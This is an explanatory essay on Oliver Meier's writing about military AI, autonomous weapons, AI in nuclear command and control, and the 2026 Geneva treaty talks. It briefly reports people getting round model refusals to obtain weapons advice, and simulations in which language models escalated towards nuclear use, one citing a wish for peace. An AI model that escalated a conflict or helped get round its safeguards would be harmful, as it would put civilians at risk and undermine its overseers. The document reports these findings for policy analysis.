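# Oliver Meier on Military AI and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons

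## Who Oliver Meier is and what the autonomous weapons debate is about

Oliver Meier is a German political scientist who works on arms control, chiefly of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He heads a programme at the European Leadership Network (ELN), a non-partisan network of past, present and future European leaders that publishes on security policy. In recent years he has also written about military uses of artificial intelligence and, in passing, about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014. They disagree about whether a new treaty should restrict them and how much control humans must keep over them.

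### Career and writings

Meier earned his doctorate at the Free University of Berlin. He worked as a researcher at VERTIC, a London centre that studies how to check whether states keep their treaties, and then joined the staff of Uta Zapf, who chaired the German parliament's subcommittee on disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation. According to the European Leadership Network's profile page, *Oliver Meier*, from 2005 to 2013 he was both international representative and correspondent of the US-based Arms Control Association and a senior researcher at IFSH, the peace research institute at the University of Hamburg. He then moved to SWP, the German Institute for International and Security Affairs in Berlin, where he became deputy head of the international security division. According to a biographical note from LSE, he later worked at IFSH's Berlin office, where he coordinated one project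 on deep cuts in nuclear arsenals and another on chemical and biological weapons.

Meier was first Policy and Research Director at the ELN. He still held that title in March 2025, when the network introduced Meier and Staack's *Focused Multilateralism* (2025), a brief on arms control between China and Germany. He has since become Head of Programme for Nuclear and Multilateral Disarmament. According to the European Leadership Network's *Nuclear and Multilateral Disarmament* page, the programme works towards lasting reductions in nuclear and other weapons.

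These are the texts in which he touches on new military technology or AI:

- Meier (2013), in *Gibt es einen Formwandel der Rüstungskontrolle?* ("Is arms control changing its form?"), names missile defence, information technology and armed drones as technologies that escape the existing rules.
- Meier's *Yes, we can?* (2020) is about Europe's response to the crisis of multilateral arms control; technology gets one sentence, on a German-backed project for rethinking arms control.
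- Fichtlscherer, Fuhrhop and colleagues (2021), in *Rüstungskontrolle für die nächste Bundesregierung*, advise the next German government. Meier is one of thirteen authors who signed the preface, which covers autonomous weapons, but his own chapter is on Iran. Elvira Rosert wrote the one on autonomous weapons.
- Meier, Brzoska and colleagues (2022), in *Für eine umfassende, globale und aktive Abrüstungs- und Rüstungskontrollpolitik*, want Germany to help shape norms on autonomous weapons and to state which military options it would itself give up.
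- In the European Leadership Network's *The fast and the deadly* (2024) Meier examines what AI does to the risks from weapons of mass destruction (WMD), with one passage on the autonomous weapons talks.
- In the European Leadership Network's *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?* (2026) he argues that AI companies will not restrain themselves and that governments have to regulate them.

Autonomous weapons are a side subject for him. His ELN profile lists his expertise as the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, disarmament and non-proliferation, Iran's nuclear programme and European security; it does not mention AI. The publications under his name in the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Index of persons* concern the US-India nuclear deal, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and China's place in arms control. RePEc records that in 2016 he wrote for SWP on chemical weapons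 in Syria and, with co-authors, on NATO missile defence. His contribution to a European Leadership Network (2026) collection for this year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is about Israel's attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. In a career interview summarised by the Wilson Center, he discusses nuclear deterrence, which he hopes international politics can one day do without, and practical steps that could reduce nuclear risks in the meantime.

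Meier comes to autonomous weapons from work on weapons of mass destruction, and he focuses on how a new technology affects a nuclear crisis or the ban on chemical weapons. Specialists such as Rosert have written about the finer points of the Geneva talks in far more detail than he has.

### How arms control is changing: the 2013 article

The 2013 article is the earliest and most general of these texts. It appeared in a forum in the German journal *S+F*, prompted by a volume that Meier had co-edited. Some contributors to that volume saw a shift from negotiated to forced disarmament. Even the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 could count as arms control under that reading.

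Meier does not accept that usage. He defines modern arms control as every form of cooperative control over militarily relevant technologies, capabilities and capacities, which excludes coercion. He accepts that coercion can help enforce rules states have already agreed to, provided it is lawful, proportionate and effective. But he thinks arms control works in the long run only where states accept its duties voluntarily and reciprocally, and where the rules include everyone who matters.

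The definition is broad so as to cover more than treaties capping existing arsenals, which is what most people had taken arms control to mean since the 1960s. By that narrower measure 2013 looked bleak, because Russia had suspended the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, North Korea had just tested its third nuclear device and the Geneva disarmament conference had been deadlocked since 1996. The broader definition also includes the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and the Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in April 2013. Meier sorts all this activity into three fields.

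Classical arms control regulates military forces to keep a stable balance between rivals. Meier argues that it is in crisis because no such balance exists. The United States accounted for about 40 percent of world military spending in 2011, and over the previous decade NATO had outspent Russia by 19 to 1. The gap is widest in future technologies such as missile defence and long-range precision weapons, which agreements based on parity can hardly regulate. China was responding by investing in cyber warfare, and Russia by emphasising its nuclear weapons as symbols of equal status. Meier saw arms races looming or already under way in both cases.

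Non-proliferation aims to prevent the misuse of sensitive technology, which is hard because technology spreads. Meier's example is the Chemical Weapons Convention. By 2013, its members had destroyed over three quarters of the more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents under international supervision. But more than 5,000 modern chemical plants, most of them now in emerging economies, could quickly switch from one product to another, and hardly any inspectors visited them. States such as China and India feared the burden of more inspections, and the inspection rules can change only by consensus.

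Meier sees the milestones in the third field, humanitarian arms control, which aims to reduce the suffering that weapons cause. Campaigners for the 1997 mine ban and the 2008 cluster munitions ban shifted the argument from military usefulness to the victims. This allowed willing states to bypass the consensus principle and conclude treaties despite resistance from China, Russia and the United States. He adds that such treaties put pressure even on states that don't join, and cites the wide condemnation of Israel for using cluster munitions in Lebanon. But Israel used them in 2006, two years before the treaty existed, so the outcry cannot have been an effect of the treaty, though it may have helped to create the norm. Meier and colleagues had a better example in 2022, when the United States, which never joined the mine ban, announced in June that it would follow important principles of that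 treaty.

In the article, Meier mainly observes that nobody has regulated future military technologies. He also warns that more accurate weapons may lower the threshold for using force. People now often make this argument about autonomy, though he does not mention autonomous weapons. His remedies are general. He writes that the strongest military powers have to come to see restraint in modern weapons technology as being in their own enlightened interest, and that norms should cover the development, production, transfer and use of weapons. He also thinks non-proliferation efforts should use new technology for monitoring and involve new actors, including private ones. This is a more hopeful view of the private sector than the one he takes of AI companies in 2026. He adds that a legally binding, verifiable treaty is not always the most promising model.

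### What makes a weapon autonomous

One weapon, a gun on a warship, shoots down incoming missiles. A missile leaves the crew only seconds to react, so they switch the gun to automatic. Its radar and computer then pick the targets and fire. It runs this way for a few minutes, over open water, against objects that look like nothing else in the sky. Another weapon is a drone that a unit launches over a contested town to search for armoured vehicles for two hours and destroy any it finds.

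Both fit the definition of an autonomous weapon because a machine selects the target and attacks it, which specialists call the critical functions. The officer who switches on the gun knows fairly well what it will hit, but the one who launches the drone does not know which vehicle it will pick, when, or who will be standing beside it. *Autonomy in weapons systems*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, makes the same distinction: defence against incoming munitions can do without human intervention if people have set suitable limits of time and space, while attacks in a cluttered environment need much more human judgement.

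The example also shows why autonomous weapons are hard to regulate. Mines and cluster munitions are recognisable objects, but autonomy, as Rosert points out in her chapter for Fichtlscherer and colleagues, is a capability that engineers can build into many different systems. Diplomats spent the first years of talks trying and failing to define it. The debate moved on when Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". Diplomats could then ask which decisions in finding, tracking and attacking a target must stay with a person.

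Human control in this sense means that people understand a use of force well enough, and have enough influence over it, to decide on it and answer for it. Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021) write in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* that this control separates a remotely piloted drone from an autonomous one. They found broad agreement that humans must keep a decisive role in killing, but no clarity about what that requires in practice. Control depends partly on how engineers design a weapon and partly on how soldiers use it, and no single standard will suit both the ship's gun and the drone.

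### The legal question and the objections beyond it

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as to any other weapon. It forbids indiscriminate attacks, which fail to distinguish between military targets and civilians. It also forbids disproportionate attacks, in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Applying both rules requires judgement. Telling a fighter from a civilian depends on context and social meaning, and people often get it wrong too.

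An unlawful attack is unlawful whoever or whatever picks the target, but the law may still need an addition because IHL was written for human beings, on the assumption that they decide. Rosert notes that it neither prohibits autonomous targeting in general nor requires human control over the critical functions. If the drone in the example destroys a school bus, it may be hard to say whether the commander, the programmer or perhaps nobody has committed a violation, a problem lawyers call a responsibility gap.

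Some critics think the legal argument misses the main point, which is that a machine that kills even a lawful target violates human dignity because it treats a person as a data point. Others worry that if machines on both sides react to each other faster than people can follow, a crisis could turn into a war before anyone steps in. *Autonomy in weapons systems* gives the example of a simulated attack on a ship that the US Air Force's chief of staff presented in 2019. Satellites, aircraft and command systems passed the target along automatically, and the only human decision left was whether to fire.

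Speed also attracts armed forces, which makes a ban harder to win than earlier ones were. States lost little military capability by giving up blinding lasers, but many of them expect autonomy to change warfare as much as the combustion engine did. In the terms of Meier's 2013 article, the talks belong to humanitarian arms control. They still run into the problem he found in classical arms control, where states with a technological lead have little wish to bargain it away.

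### The Geneva talks and the kinds of rule they can produce

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. Its purpose, as Sauer quotes it in *Stepping back from the brink*, is to ban or restrict weapons that "cause unnecessary or unjustifiable suffering to combatants" or harm civilians indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and the prohibitions are in protocols that its members add, such as the one on blinding lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be added in the same way.

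The members held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016. Morley reported in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (2015) that representatives of 88 countries at the April 2015 meeting agreed that control over such weapons was important but could not agree on how to achieve it. Pakistan, Cuba, Ecuador and the Holy See wanted a ban. Michael Meier, the State Department official who led the American delegation, urged delegates to work on understanding the issue before considering outcomes. He has no connection to Oliver Meier's work.

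Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the discussions. Despite its name, it is a diplomatic body open to all the convention's members. It uses the UN's term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Bruun quotes its mandate in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, which was to explore options and agree on possible recommendations. The group cannot make law, but it can submit a text to the convention's members, who then decide whether to negotiate. Its chair has been collecting elements for a possible instrument in an evolving draft known as the rolling text.

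Both the group and the convention work by consensus, so a single government can block a decision that all the others support. After Russia, which had just invaded Ukraine, boycotted a round of the talks, SWP (2022) judged that the consensus rule made regulation increasingly unlikely. One argument for the rule is that a treaty accepted by all the main military powers will restrain more weapons than one they ignore. The obvious counterexample is the mine ban, which was agreed outside the CCW.

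Any agreement governments reach could be either legally binding or political. A binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol, creates legal duties for the states that join it. A government that breaks a political instrument, such as a declaration or a set of principles, risks only its reputation. Political instruments are easier to agree on, and Rosert accepts them as first steps towards a norm, but she does not think they are enough for a technology with this much military appeal. She cites research on the mine ban to argue that states are more likely to respect norms written into treaties, even treaties they have not joined. Meier's 2013 remark that a treaty is not always the best model is more open to political instruments. In 2021, however, he and his twelve co-authors recommended a legally binding agreement on autonomy in weapons.

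## How military AI weakens human control, in Meier's account

Meier gives his fullest account of how AI affects human control in "The fast and the deadly", which he wrote for a German Foreign Office conference in June 2024. The European Leadership Network also published it. He argues that AI speeds up the development of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, makes them easier for non-experts to obtain, and lowers the threshold for using them. The most pressing risk, in his view, is that AI leads to the use of nuclear weapons.

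### Faster development and easier access

Meier writes that AI can make weapons research and production more efficient, even where the technology is old. Making the material for a nuclear bomb still takes large, expensive plants, but AI can help to run them better. He worries more about chemistry and biology, where software can predict the effects of a substance and save researchers long and costly laboratory work. He cites an experiment in which Filippa Lentzos and colleagues used an AI on ordinary hardware to generate 40,000 molecules that met the toxicity score they had set. It took less than six hours. Meier takes this to mean that the molecules were probably more toxic than publicly known chemical warfare agents.

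However, the scores were computer predictions. A molecule with a high score might be impossible to make, or less poisonous than predicted. After a year of surveys, interviews and workshops with specialists, Bajema and Zarka (2025) conclude in *Revolution or Evolution?* that AI has so far brought an evolution in the spread of these weapons, not yet a revolution. For nuclear weapons, they expect AI to improve efficiency much more than access.

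Meier worries that AI could advise terrorists or other illicit actors on how to build such weapons from scratch. Companies instruct their models to refuse, but he expects people to find ways around these limits, and he thinks the spread of the models may become the bigger problem. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent), a difference that is not statistically significant.

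The AI users did get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though the plausible range ran from a modest decrease to more than a doubling. So the trial doesn't refute Meier, especially as the models date from mid-2025 and newer ones are much more capable. But it suggests that advice was not the main thing these beginners lacked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

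### A lower threshold for use

Meier writes that all nuclear weapon states have begun to integrate AI into their nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which they monitor nuclear weapons and order their use. That claim may have been too strong for 2024. Alice Saltini, then a policy fellow at the ELN, is more cautious in her chapter of Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2025). She writes that the five recognised nuclear powers are considering integration, and that most of the relevant information is secret. By September 2026, the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative described integration as under way (*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*).

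Armed forces want AI to analyze satellite and radar data because it is fast. It can sort through far more data than people can and may spot an incoming missile sooner, which Meier considers a benefit. But the same analysis can also help a military plan its own strikes, and rivals cannot see whether it is meant for warning or attack.

Suppose one state connects AI to its satellites to get earlier warning of an attack. Its rival cannot tell whether the software also tracks the rival's missile launchers, which would let the first state destroy them before they fire. Strategists call such an attack a disarming strike. A government that fears a disarming strike has a reason to launch before it loses its weapons, so it shortens its launch procedures. The first state notices and does the same. Meier calls this a race to the bottom in nuclear decision-making. It can happen even if neither side wants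 a war and the AI is not very good.

With less time to decide, people are more likely to rely on a machine that may be wrong. Meier says that the data may be incomplete or manipulated by an adversary, and that the models themselves are not objective. He considers these problems structural and hard to fix. His source on bias is a UN study of gender norms in machine learning, which is not closely related to missile warning, though the general point that training shapes a model's output still applies. Saltini gives reasons for error that apply more directly to warning systems. Deep-learning models can produce false detections with high confidence, so a warning system might classify a harmless signal as a missile, or miss a real one. The models are also so opaque that an operator may be unable to find out why.

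Meier's last worry is that military AI will favour fighting. If engineers design and train a system for war, it may be good at finding targets and much worse at finding ways to calm a crisis. He cites no experiment, but there is now some evidence of a related effect. Saltini describes a simulation in which five language models tended to escalate, and one model's stated reason for moving towards nuclear war was a wish for peace. Military training cannot explain this behaviour, because the models were off the shelf. She thinks developers could probably train it out of them, but that it would remain hard to predict what the models do in situations unlike their training. In a King's College London study, which a guest commentator discusses in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises.

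### Why a human "in the loop" is not enough

Governments usually answer such worries by promising to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that no nuclear weapon launches unless a person decides to launch it. Meier calls the nuclear states' consensus on this important, but objects that they may understand human control in very different ways.

He gives no examples. Official statements contain some, but they show less agreement than the word "consensus" suggests. In a 2022 working paper, which Saltini quotes, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep humans involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 2022 wording also covers the warnings and analysis that inform a decision. A state could fully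 automate its warning system and still honour the 2024 wording, as long as its president gives the order. Russia has made no comparable statement, and Saltini notes that there is no simple way to verify any of these promises.

Short decision times also make human control difficult. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response, but manoeuvring hypersonic weapons cut this to less than ten minutes because sensors detect them later. Saltini warns that operators may become mere observers if AI works faster than they can follow. They would still have the authority to say no but would understand too little of the situation to use it well.

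### What an operator can check in ten minutes

A hypothetical calculation, not taken from Meier, shows how serious this is. Suppose an AI warning system repeatedly assesses sensor data, and an attack is really under way in 1 of every 10,000 assessments. The system detects 99 percent of attacks. When there is no attack, it raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time.

This sounds reliable. But over 10,000 assessments the system will probably catch the one real attack and also raise about 100 false alarms. The probability that any given alarm is right is

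(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 percent. An operator who has heard that the system is "99 percent accurate" could easily believe the opposite. Better software helps less than one might expect: if engineers cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, an alarm would still be right only about half the time.

If the operator has ten minutes, the most useful check is whether a different kind of sensor also detects the missiles. If a radar has the same error rates as the first system and its errors are independent, a second alarm raises the probability of an attack to about 50 percent. A third independent alarm raises it to 99 percent. The operator can also look for equipment faults and consider whether the number of missiles makes sense for a first strike and whether anyone has a political reason to attack.

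But ten minutes is not enough to find out why the model classified the signal as a missile, or to rule out tampering with the data. It may not even be enough to check whether the second source is independent. If both systems use the same satellite, or if engineers trained both on the same examples, they may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that the missile is real.

No one knows how often attacks occur, because there is no record of nuclear wars from which to estimate the rate. In a crisis so severe that an attack is under way in 1 of every 100 assessments, the same alarm would be right half the time. Leaders who already fear a disarming strike will therefore find an alarm far more convincing than calmer leaders would. The mutual suspicion Meier describes makes a false alarm more dangerous even if the technology stays the same.

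Actual warning systems are better than this one because they combine several sensors and have people assess the results. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing American systems as semi-automated and thinks AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. AI would help as an additional, independent check, but if it merges every source into one verdict before the operator sees anything, the operator can no longer compare the sources.

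### Slowing the merger with weapons of mass destruction

Meier wants governments to slow AI's merger with research, production and military planning for weapons of mass destruction, but he thinks it would be "a fool's errand" to try to slow AI's development as a whole. The narrower approach would leave room for uses he welcomes and thinks governments neglect, such as searching large amounts of data for signs that a state is cheating on a treaty.

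Meier wants different approaches for different weapons. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons already ban all agents made for hostile purposes, whether or not AI was involved, so the main task is to monitor how the technology changes. The nuclear powers are under no such ban, so for them he relies on mutual understandings about the limits of AI in command and control, and on reviews of whether their safeguards would work.

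Slowing only the dangerous uses of AI looks more feasible in nuclear command than in chemistry and biology laboratories. A handful of governments run the nuclear systems and can decide to leave software out of them. In chemistry and biology, much the same tools serve medicine and weapons, and Meier writes that AI spreads easily and that export controls can hardly contain it. He doesn't explain how a government would slow a model's dangerous uses without also slowing its other uses.

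Meier also wants to prevent spillover, where the use of AI in conventional forces leads to its use in nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. He reasons that conventional forces and these weapons face similar pressures to shorten decision times and increase autonomy, so he thinks the Geneva discussions of autonomous weapons matter for nuclear weapons as well.

Meier doesn't say how spillover would happen, but it could happen through habit. An American project that Reinhold and colleagues describe aims to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Officers used to such tools may come to expect them in a nuclear headquarters too.

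Spillover could also happen without any AI in nuclear command, because conventional systems can threaten nuclear forces. According to AI Frontiers, both sides used AI for targeting in this year's war between the United States and Iran, and American drones tried to find hidden missiles before the Iranians could fire them. Nuclear powers also hide mobile missiles, and they may see a conventional system that is good at finding launchers as preparation for a disarming strike. Rules that apply only to nuclear command would not remove this fear, so Meier's remedy has to cover more of conventional forces than his brief remark on spillover suggests.

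### Do militaries want to automate nuclear decisions?

The commentator in AI Frontiers thinks much of this debate is about the wrong danger. Armed forces buy AI for jobs such as finding moving targets and striking them repeatedly, whereas nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. Political leaders do not want to give up the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to do so. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published found none for nuclear decisions.

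That is a good argument against the idea of a machine that launches missiles on its own, although published requests are weak evidence about work a state would keep secret. The commentator may also overlook a motive. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat to retaliate is more believable if the leader who makes it cannot back out, and automation is one way to remove that option.

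Meier worries about AI in warning, planning and advice, rather than predicting that governments will hand over the launch decision. The commentator shares much of this worry, warning in the same piece that AI fuels arms races, misperception and haste. They differ on the remedy. The commentator dismisses measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons as purely symbolic and would regulate hypersonic weapons first. Regulating them would usefully give the operator in the example more time to compare sensors, but it would not make the alarm more reliable or stop an AI system from hiding a conflict between two sensors' readings.

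### Autonomous attacks in Ukraine

In conventional war, some forces have apparently already let machines choose targets. In June 2026 *New Scientist* reported on a Ukrainian test from around mid-2024. According to Tom's Hardware, the Ukrainians sent ten drones to the front in an AI-controlled "Terminator Mode" meant to destroy everything in a given area. They later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the ten drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) rightly treats the report as unconfirmed. The account comes from a drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, speaking at a Ukrainian embassy press event two years after the test.

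There is more evidence for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the *New York Times* investigation. The drones carried cameras but no antennas and transmitted no radio signals. Each contained a small Nvidia computer worth a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian experts who examined the code said it showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. They believe that an operator sent the drone to a petrol station and left it to choose a target there, such as a propane tank. These findings all come from the Ukrainian side. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article does not show that of the drone that killed the three people.

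According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), that drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station, and its debris killed the victims. If this is right, the software may never have selected them as targets. Either way, people decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and a rule requiring a person to approve the final target would not by itself have prevented the attack.

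In the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses both incidents to argue that existing law depends too heavily on human intent. He wants enforceable duties for states that deploy unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that develop them. His argument fits the Ukrainian test better, because the machines there operated on their own across a whole area, whereas in Zaporizhzhia an operator chose the petrol station and a court could at least ask why.

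Both reports support Meier's claim that war creates pressure for autonomy. As Reinhold and colleagues point out, AI allows weapons to operate where communications fail, and a drone that needs no radio link is much harder to jam. The technical step was also small, because both armies already used software on a large scale to lock onto targets that operators had picked. Letting the software pick the target took one more function. Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea. In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, Kakissis (2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year.

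None of this is evidence of spillover into nuclear forces. An army can absorb the loss of a cheap drone that picks the wrong target, but a single mistake with a nuclear weapon could be catastrophic, so governments have far more reason to be cautious. Still, a nuclear warning system could change in similarly small steps. It might first flag suspicious signals, then rank them by urgency, and eventually recommend a response, while a president still gives the final order.

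## The Geneva treaty talks and the role of Germany and Europe

Meier gives the Geneva talks only a few sentences in his 2024 commentary for the European Leadership Network. He thinks the GGE is doing important work by trying to spell out what international humanitarian law requires of weapons that act without human control, and that the results will also matter for weapons of mass destruction. In the commentary, he neither demands nor predicts a treaty on autonomous weapons.

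He has similar hopes for the conference on autonomous weapons that Austria held in Vienna in April 2024. It took place outside the CCW, so no government had a veto, but the conference also had no power to make decisions. It ended with a summary by its Austrian chair. Meier thinks the legal, ethical and humanitarian questions that participants raised there are likely to inform later decisions about AI in weapons of mass destruction.

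The GGE has since finished the work Meier described, and in November 2026 the CCW's members had to decide what to do with it.

### From guiding principles to a rolling text

In 2019 the group produced its first result, a list of eleven guiding principles, including that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. At the 2021 review conference, many governments wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty but could not get consensus. Two years later they settled for a smaller task. As the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025) recalled, the group was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be, including whether it would be binding.

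Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, collected these elements in the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was still very provisional. Its first lines record the understanding that nothing has reached consensus until everything has, so any government could reopen any sentence until the last day. The opening words of the first element were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark unsettled wording.

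Even so, 42 states declared in a joint statement in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the statement as new common ground. The sponsors of a working paper for the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties that November called the text a work in progress, but a "sufficient basis to fulfil the mandate" of the group. This was a weaker claim, because the mandate required only elements. The meeting did not take the matter further. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, it lasted 31 minutes, and delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

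The UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. It cannot write rules for the CCW, but it can put pressure on the CCW's members and organise separate talks, as it did in New York in May 2025. The resolution its disarmament committee adopted in November 2025 was less ambitious. Stop Killer Robots complained that it only encouraged "further exchanges" and did not provide for another round of consultations.

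By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them members of the CCW. But the group still had to agree on its report unanimously, and the easiest way to reach agreement was to cut whatever someone disliked. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium's delegation warned against a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

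The group adopted its report on the night of 4 September. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) presented this as an agreement by all 128 CCW members on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use.

日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article based on the conference papers, gives the most detailed account of the contents. A weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system if it can identify, select and attack a target, with potentially lethal effect, without an operator stepping in. It does not count if the people who plan or carry out the attack choose the specific target and timing. Responsibility can never pass to the machine, and states should keep such weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should also suitably limit the types of target and the duration, area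 and scale of an operation. Where feasible, someone should be able to stop or disable the weapon. States should also guard against biased data and against automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine too readily.

The ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open water easily meets all these requirements. The drone that searches a contested town for two hours is a harder case. Its users would have to justify the area and the time, but the elements do not forbid them to launch it. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia is even harder to classify. If the Ukrainian experts are right, the operator chose the petrol station and left the software to choose what to hit there, so governments could disagree about whether anyone had decided on "the specific target".

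Some of the most consequential military AI falls outside the experts' agreed description of autonomous weapons. According to WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026), the United States used AI to select about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran. One was a girls' school in Minab, where the monitoring group Airwars counts more than 168 dead. The American military has not published its investigation, so it is unclear what part the software played. But if officers approved the target and the time of the strike, the weapon was not autonomous under that description, even if they knew little about the building.

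This limits what Meier can expect the talks to achieve on nuclear weapons. A missile warning system does not attack anything, so it is not an autonomous weapon, and the CCW also deals with conventional arms. The passage on automation bias would apply well to an operator with ten minutes to judge a missile warning, but the nuclear powers would have to take up the idea voluntarily in another forum.

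The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, found the September report thin for a different reason. In its view, the group had confirmed general principles of IHL without agreeing on what to prohibit or restrict. The ICRC wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour their users cannot predict. The second ban had broad support but was dropped from the final text. In 2024 Meier praised the group for trying to explain what existing law requires, and its report more or less does that. Governments that consider existing law sufficient could regard the group's work as almost finished.

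### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference, a meeting they hold every five years. Rohrbach (2026), in *Maschine am Abzug*, described it as perhaps the last chance to ban automated killing. The GGE's mandate was about to expire, and there were three proposals for a new one.

| | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
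|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision of the conference | An instrument whose legal nature is open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

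The United States argued that governments can revise a non-binding instrument as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia likewise said that existing law already covers these weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The seven states replied that negotiators should settle the open questions while drafting a protocol, instead of discussing them again.

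Most governments leaned towards a treaty. Midweek, the campaign published its count under the title *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so some may have been less committed than the title suggests.

On the first day of the conference, Russia blocked the agenda and demanded a change to the rules of procedure that would have kept observers such as the European Union from speaking. From Tuesday, delegates discussed autonomous weapons in informal sessions behind closed doors. They never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they did not formally review how the convention was working. The final document does not name the states that objected.

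*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the fullest account of the last night. Magnus Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. According to him, a clear majority had backed the protocol with the 2028 deadline earlier in the week, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets. On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, though nobody seemed to know what that was. Over the next hours the majority offered first an ordinary protocol, then an instrument that states would presume to be a protocol, and then one with "binding and non-binding elements".

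At about two in the morning, the text still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected both the negotiations and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

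The GGE must now work out an instrument by consensus and report to the CCW's members in 2028. It will examine how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. The report must also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet for the first time on 1 March 2027.

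This is a small advance on the previous mandate, because the group will now write an instrument and not just its elements. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called it "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that members had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

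Løvold's conclusion that Russia and the United States got what they wanted is slightly overstated for the United States. Washington had asked for an instrument that was non-binding from the outset, with a final report only in 2031, but the group must now take up the question of a protocol by 2028. Either country can still block a decision, so this concession matters only if both have changed their positions by then.

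### Why one objection is enough

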